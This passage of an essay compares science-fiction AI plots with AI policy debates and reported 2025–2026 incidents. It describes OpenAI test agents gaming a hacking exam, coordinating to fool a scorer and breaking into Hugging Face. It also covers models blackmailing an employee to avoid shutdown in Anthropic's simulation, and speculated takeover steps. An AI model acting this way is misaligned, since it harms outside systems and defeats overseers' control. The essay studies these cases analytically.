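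| Role of science and technology | AI takes over research and leaves people behind | More technology can solve any material problem | Research is political and should serve community needs |
| Human agency | A brief chance to agree on a global "off switch" | Entrepreneurs create progress if governments let them | Grassroots resistance can change the direction |

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts are deterministic. Each presents the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt the remedy its writers prefer, which leaves little room for other policies. They recommend a "pragmatic" approach in which governments run small trials, record the harm AI actually does, and keep revising the rules.

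Their definition of determinism is too broad. A doctor who says that an untreated infection will kill the patient recommends treatment because the outcome is not fixed. MIRI's argument for a global halt has the same form. Its prediction may be wrong, and a halt may not be the only way to prevent the outcome, but neither error would make the argument deterministic.

Oldenburg and Papyshev's discussion of nuclear power shows that the real disagreement is over whether people will be able to learn from AI accidents. American regulators improved their rules after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima, and most AI failures so far have also been small enough to learn from. People who fear extinction reply that the worst AI failure would leave nobody to revise the rules. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge this difference but leave open whether a survivable accident would come first. The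 case for a pragmatic approach depends largely on the answer, because the approach relies on learning from accidents.

Their method also cannot show that these pictures influenced any government. After comparing the texts, they look for similar assumptions in the policies of the EU and five countries. They argue, for instance, that Joe Biden's 2023 executive order treated computing power as a measure of danger, because its reporting rules applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Officials could have chosen that measure because companies can calculate it before they train a model. MIRI published *The Problem* two years after the order, so that text could not have influenced it, though its ideas are much older.

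Oldenburg and Papyshev say they do not know how such ideas reach policymakers, and suggest that later researchers interview the people involved. They do not analyse any fiction, and stories appear mainly in their account of Andreessen. He links cautious people with *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator* to make regulation look foolish, and so tries to produce a disabling effect.

In September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted the open letter on extinction in her annual speech to the European Parliament. She was quoting researchers and executives rather than a film, but this doesn't show that the warning changed any law.

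### Whether to disown the Terminator

The Future of Life Institute, which Heffernan includes among the groups that made fictional fears respectable, has complained about *The Terminator* for years. In MIT Media Lab's copy of Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's Futures programme, recalls that at first "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it". The article says that entertainment strongly shapes how people see AI, but the Texas survey it cites, by Nader and colleagues, found only associations.

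Javorsky objects that people picture a powerful AI as having a "Machiavellian soul", when real systems have "no malevolence" and no human intent. Her colleague Max Tegmark similarly listed evil AI and robots among common myths on the institute's website. He wrote that the real concern is a very competent system whose goals differ from ours, and that such a system needs only an internet connection to cause trouble.

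Others think the correction goes too far. In 2022 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many people discuss AI risk, published a post titled "AI Risk is like Terminator; Stop Saying it's Not". The plot partly supports this view. Skynet has no body of its own, attacks to avoid being switched off, and strikes Russia more out of strategy than hatred. Heffernan quotes a list of dangers from the Center for AI Safety, the group behind the open letter, including that AIs might seek power, deceive people and "resist shutdown". Campaigners who cite that list while saying the risk is nothing like *The Terminator* will sound evasive.

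The films differ from the expert arguments in other ways. In the films, Skynet becomes dangerous when it becomes self-aware, but Good's argument does not require a conscious machine, and Chalmers measures intelligence purely by behaviour. The androids and the long war also suggest that people would have time to organise a resistance. Someone who learned about the risk from the films could reasonably conclude that a brave enough army would be a good safeguard.

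Whether to accept the comparison with science fiction may depend on the audience. The experiment by Bingaman and colleagues suggested that a picture of a menacing film AI may strengthen a warning but has little effect alone, so a campaigner who wants to worry the public might lose little by accepting the comparison. It is riskier with officials and established organisations, since the association with science fiction once helped to put disarmament groups off the subject of autonomous weapons. But people who warn about AI can now name supporters as respected as Hinton and Bengio.

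A campaigner could also accept one scene and reject the rest. The operators' failed attempt to turn Skynet off matches a danger that researchers study, and it raises the practical question of whether the people in charge of any real system could still shut it down.

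## What AI systems did in 2025 and 2026, compared with the stories

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents left a long written record of what they did and the reasons they gave, so the conventions of fiction can now be compared with a real loss of control.

### An exam that many agents could not pass

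In early July OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each task names a weakness in a piece of software and tells the agent to retrieve a hidden piece of data using only that weakness. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone. The fullest account of what they did instead is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning.

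ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs are impossible to crack in the way the instructions require. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

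Within hours the agents had found a way to produce the correct answer to any task. But they believed an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had cheated. They spent most of their joint effort trying to fool this scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI wasn't using such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

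The evidence for this motive is the reasoning that the agents wrote as they worked. METR used software to label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. According to the labels, 97 showed interest in the scorer, which was the main motive for about 60, while about 30 mainly sought solutions or records of other agents' work. The labels are rough, because the investigators had no time to check them in detail and the software ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as some of the attackers. OpenAI also set the dates the inquiry covered and could remove confidential material, although METR says it noted any important removals in its report.

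Many agents recognised that they had gone beyond their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another called the attack malicious and refused to take part. A third asked the group whether it should email a real researcher for data, and dropped the idea when another agent objected. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

### The plot and the record

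| Feature | Usual convention | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Body | A robot, or a computer with one voice | Software without a body |
| Number of actors | One machine, or an army that obeys one mind | About 700 agents that divided up the work, with several coordinators |
| Motive | Hatred, freedom, survival or power | Learning how a test scored its answers |
| Visibility | An open revolt | OpenAI did not know for about a week |
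| Who stopped it | A hero who outfights or outargues the machine | Most agents stopped for unknown reasons, and Hugging Face shut out the rest |

The number of agents surprised specialists too. *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) says earlier accounts had put it at one or two. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected a few agents that had broken out separately to get the answer key. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists five such mistakes, including not foreseeing that agents would risk failing their own tasks to help the group. Cotra could have formed these expectations from real incidents rather than films, since in the typical public case six months earlier, a single agent had edited a test or opened an answer file.

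OpenAI had warnings. On July 4 the agents' activity caused an outage, and staff investigated, rebuilt the affected system and restarted the experiments three days later. According to Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, the leaders handling the outage did not know about the agents' messages or why they mattered. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face on July 20 and went public on July 21.

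The attack ended without a confrontation. Many of the attackers, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on July 12, and METR suspects that some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the others on July 13. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI-assisted monitoring first flagged the intrusion. When staff asked commercial AI models to help analyse it, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the evidence looked like an attack. The staff switched to a downloadable model, which helped them work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. People made the decisive choices, as in a human-centred plot, but they relied on AI to find out what had happened.

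### What some stories got right

Several well-known stories break the usual conventions described in the table. Arthur C. Clarke's *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), the sequel to *2001: A Space Odyssey*, explains that HAL 9000 killed members of its crew because it had been ordered to report information accurately and also to hide the mission's purpose from them, and it could not do both. With both HAL and the agents given an impossible task, people asked a capable machine to do a job it couldn't complete as specified, and it found a harmful way around the problem.

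Forlini reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the hardest 22%. Engadget quotes OpenAI's list of causes, which includes "persistence on seemingly impossible tasks" and agents adopting goals from one another.

In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), an American defence computer detects a Soviet counterpart that its makers knew nothing about. The two machines start talking and develop a language that no human can follow. The OpenAI agents made a similar discovery, and one wrote, "We've found other agents!" Their messages were dense with abbreviations, but investigators could still read many of them. The computer in *WarGames* has the motive closest to that of the agents, because it endangers the world while trying to win a game.

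Nick Bostrom's argument that power is useful for almost any goal also fits what happened fairly well. The agents' goal was to pass a test, yet 66 of the 100 in METR's sample showed a broader interest in obtaining shared computing resources or access credentials. The agents were far less capable than the superintelligence Bostrom described and never found a general way to fool the scorer.

A reader commented under Hugging Face's announcement that the attack was "Literally the plot of terminator 2", and another replied that it was *Terminator 3*. The first reader had remembered a famous title and a general sense of danger rather than a plot. The third film is closer to the attack because Skynet spreads in it as software through ordinary computers, but Skynet's purpose there is still to destroy humanity.

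### One incident, chosen afterwards

With enough stories to choose from, some will match the incident by chance. Suppose that a story picked at random has an independent one-in-three chance of agreeing with the incident on each of the table's five features. It would then have a 1 in 243 chance of agreeing on all five, so a thousand stories about AI would include about four perfect matches on average, even if none of the writers had any foresight. The choice of features also affects the result, and a table about deception and disobedience would have made the usual plots seem much more accurate.

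The Hugging Face break-in was one of many incidents this comparison could have used. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta later said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. People remember the Hugging Face case partly because it was dramatic, so choosing it introduces good-story bias into the comparison.

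Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating of six months earlier, the July incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover that would begin inside an AI company. Cotra also described the steps that might follow, starting with agents that secretly keep themselves running on the company's computers. But the percentage is an impression, and no AI takeover has happened to compare it with. The agents in July were mostly trying to fool a scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they were reasoning about how to hide from people.

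Some of the worst alleged harms from AI do not resemble the rebellions in fiction. In November 2025, seven lawsuits in California claimed that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide or harmful delusions, including some with no earlier mental health problems (Fortune, 2025). On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). Later that month, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported a wider investigation, and OpenAI said it was cooperating.

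In these allegations, the chatbot answers one person at a time. It doesn't escape, seize anything or disobey its owner, and the accused are a company and its chief executive. In its *Complaint* (2026), Florida says that generative AI was virtually unknown "outside of science fiction" until a few years ago, but the harm it alleges is closer to that of a dangerous consumer product. People who expect AI to turn on its makers could easily miss the harm a system does to customers while working as its makers intended.

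### Models that have read the stories

Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text in enormous collections of writing, which include novels, plot summaries, film reviews and arguments about whether AI will kill everyone. A model may therefore behave like a fictional AI because it has learned how fictional AIs behave, which further complicates comparisons between real AI and fiction.

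Anthropic raised this possibility after an experiment in 2025. Researchers gave AI models control of email accounts at invented companies. In one scenario, the model learned that an employee was having an affair and was about to shut it down. Some models blackmailed the employee. *Agentic misalignment* stresses that the experiment used simulations with fictional people, and that Anthropic had not seen such behaviour in real use.

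A year later, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considered three explanations for the blackmail by Claude, Anthropic's model. Training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or Claude might have picked up bad habits from training in other skills. The researchers favoured the third explanation, that safety training had used almost only ordinary chats and so had not prepared Claude to act through email and other tools. In their view, Claude treated the test as the start of a "dramatic story" and fell back on what it had learned earlier, "most likely" from science fiction, about how AIs behave.

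In a related test, the model behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. This suggests that safety training changed how the model plays the character "Claude" more than how it plays other characters, which stayed closer to the AIs the model had read about.

They then tried to change those expectations with new stories:

1. They had a model write fiction about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave. The stories were not about blackmail. Many showed an AI staying calm and considerate in a difficult conversation, and narrated its reasons.
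2. They trained a model on these stories, and then on ordinary chat transcripts.
3. They compared it with a model that had the chat training but not the stories.

The stories reduced bad behaviour in the tests. In a larger experiment, the researchers added about 12,000 stories to a set of documents about the constitution, and rates of blackmail and other misconduct fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The best combination of documents and stories cut blackmail from 65% to 19%.

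This is good evidence that fiction can improve a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that fiction caused the blackmail, because a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. Other remedies also worked. When the team trained a model on thousands of examples of an AI refusing similar temptations, the average rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%, but when the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of chats with no science fiction, in which the AI advised people on their own ethical dilemmas, worked at least as well. Kutasov and colleagues also say they don't know which qualities of the stories mattered.

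News coverage was less careful. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes Anthropic as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". That description covers news reports, forum posts and safety research as well as novels, but the headline mentions only fiction.

### Adding and removing text about AI

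A more direct test is to change what a model reads and retrain it from scratch. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four versions of a small language model. They then gave each version thousands of scenarios with one acceptable action and one bad one, such as whether an AI should secretly make its successor loyal to itself. The percentages show how often each version chose the bad action. The researchers had written matching documents to add to the training text for the scenarios in the middle column, but not for those in the last column.

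| What the model read | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Training on discussion of AI made the models behave worse, since removing it lowered the rate of bad choices. But the model trained on very little of it still chose the bad action 31% of the time in the first set of scenarios. Extra documents about bad AIs had a small effect in that set, bringing the rate to 51%, and no effect in the second. Guessing would produce a rate of 50%, so 51% hardly shows a settled preference for bad actions. The documents about well-behaved AIs had by far the largest effect.

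Surprisingly, after all four models were given the same later training in helpfulness and safety, the one trained on extra documents about bad AIs behaved better than the one trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make such behaviour easier to train away. If so, removing every depiction of an evil computer from the training data might not be the best policy.

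The experiment also does not isolate fiction. The filter removed ordinary discussion of AI as well as passages about HAL, and the added documents imitated research papers and news articles as well as stories. A version that removed only novels and films would show how much of the effect comes from fiction. The models also answered only multiple-choice questions and did not carry out long tasks.

### Prophecy or imitation

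When a model trained on stories about scheming computers schemes in a test, it may be copying those stories, so the test doesn't show that science fiction writers predicted its behavior. In the same way, a screenwriter hasn't predicted a bank robbery if the robber copied the heist film.

A match between an AI's behavior and a story is weaker evidence of the author's foresight if the AI may be imitating the story. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an AI that had read no fiction would match a given story 60% of the time if the author understood how such machines behave, and 20% of the time if not. A match is then three times as likely if the author understood, so it is reasonable evidence of foresight. Now suppose the AI has read the story and has a 50% chance of imitating it, regardless of what the author understood. The chance of a match rises to 80% if the author understood and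 60% if not. A match is now only a third more likely if the author understood, so it is weak evidence of foresight.

Models are trained on many stories about machines that hate people or want to rule them, so imitation should push their behaviour towards those plots. This makes it more informative when their behaviour differs from the stories. The agents in July wrote mostly about a scorer, which is stronger evidence against the usual villain's motive than it would be if their training data had contained no such villains.

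Imitation of fiction is a better explanation for the blackmail test than for the break-in. The blackmail scenario reads like a short thriller, with a secret affair and a deadline. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had been given a technical exam, and their behaviour resembles reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to earn a high score. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, can produce this habit without any influence from fiction. METR's inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so fiction may still have contributed. In the comments on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one reader noticed parallels with "The Terrarium", a story on the same site in which agents press others to sacrifice themselves. Another thought that anything people write about AI matters far less than the decisions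 of researchers at the leading companies.

An AI can be dangerous even if it is only imitating the evil AIs in stories. The Next Web (2026) makes this point about the blackmail experiment, arguing that an AI playing an evil AI is not very different from one. The victim of a real blackmail attempt would not care where the model had learned it. A good score on the blackmail test does not show that the danger is gone. The Next Web reports that every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero, but Kutasov and colleagues say that two models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, had trained on very similar scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

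Ed Finn, who directs a centre for science and the imagination at Arizona State University, argues in an October 2026 essay that "the stories about what AI *might be* shape what AI *actually becomes*". He describes two ways this happens. Models learn from stories and slip into different characters when users prompt them to, a tendency Anthropic has used to improve behaviour. The people who build AI also read the stories, or misread them. Sam Altman referred to the film *Her* when he introduced a new version of ChatGPT, and Finn finds it hard to see how anyone could treat that film, let alone *The Terminator*, as a goal.

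The experiments support the first route, as long as "shape" doesn't mean "determine". For the second, Finn offers examples of what executives and engineers say, but these don't show that the same people would have built anything different without the films. Drawing on the historian Jill Lepore, he also argues that the rise of AI only looks inevitable and depends on choices that people keep making. The July record fits that part of his argument well. People at OpenAI chose a test with many impossible tasks, gave some agents enough computing time to run for days, and restarted the experiments after the agents caused an outage.
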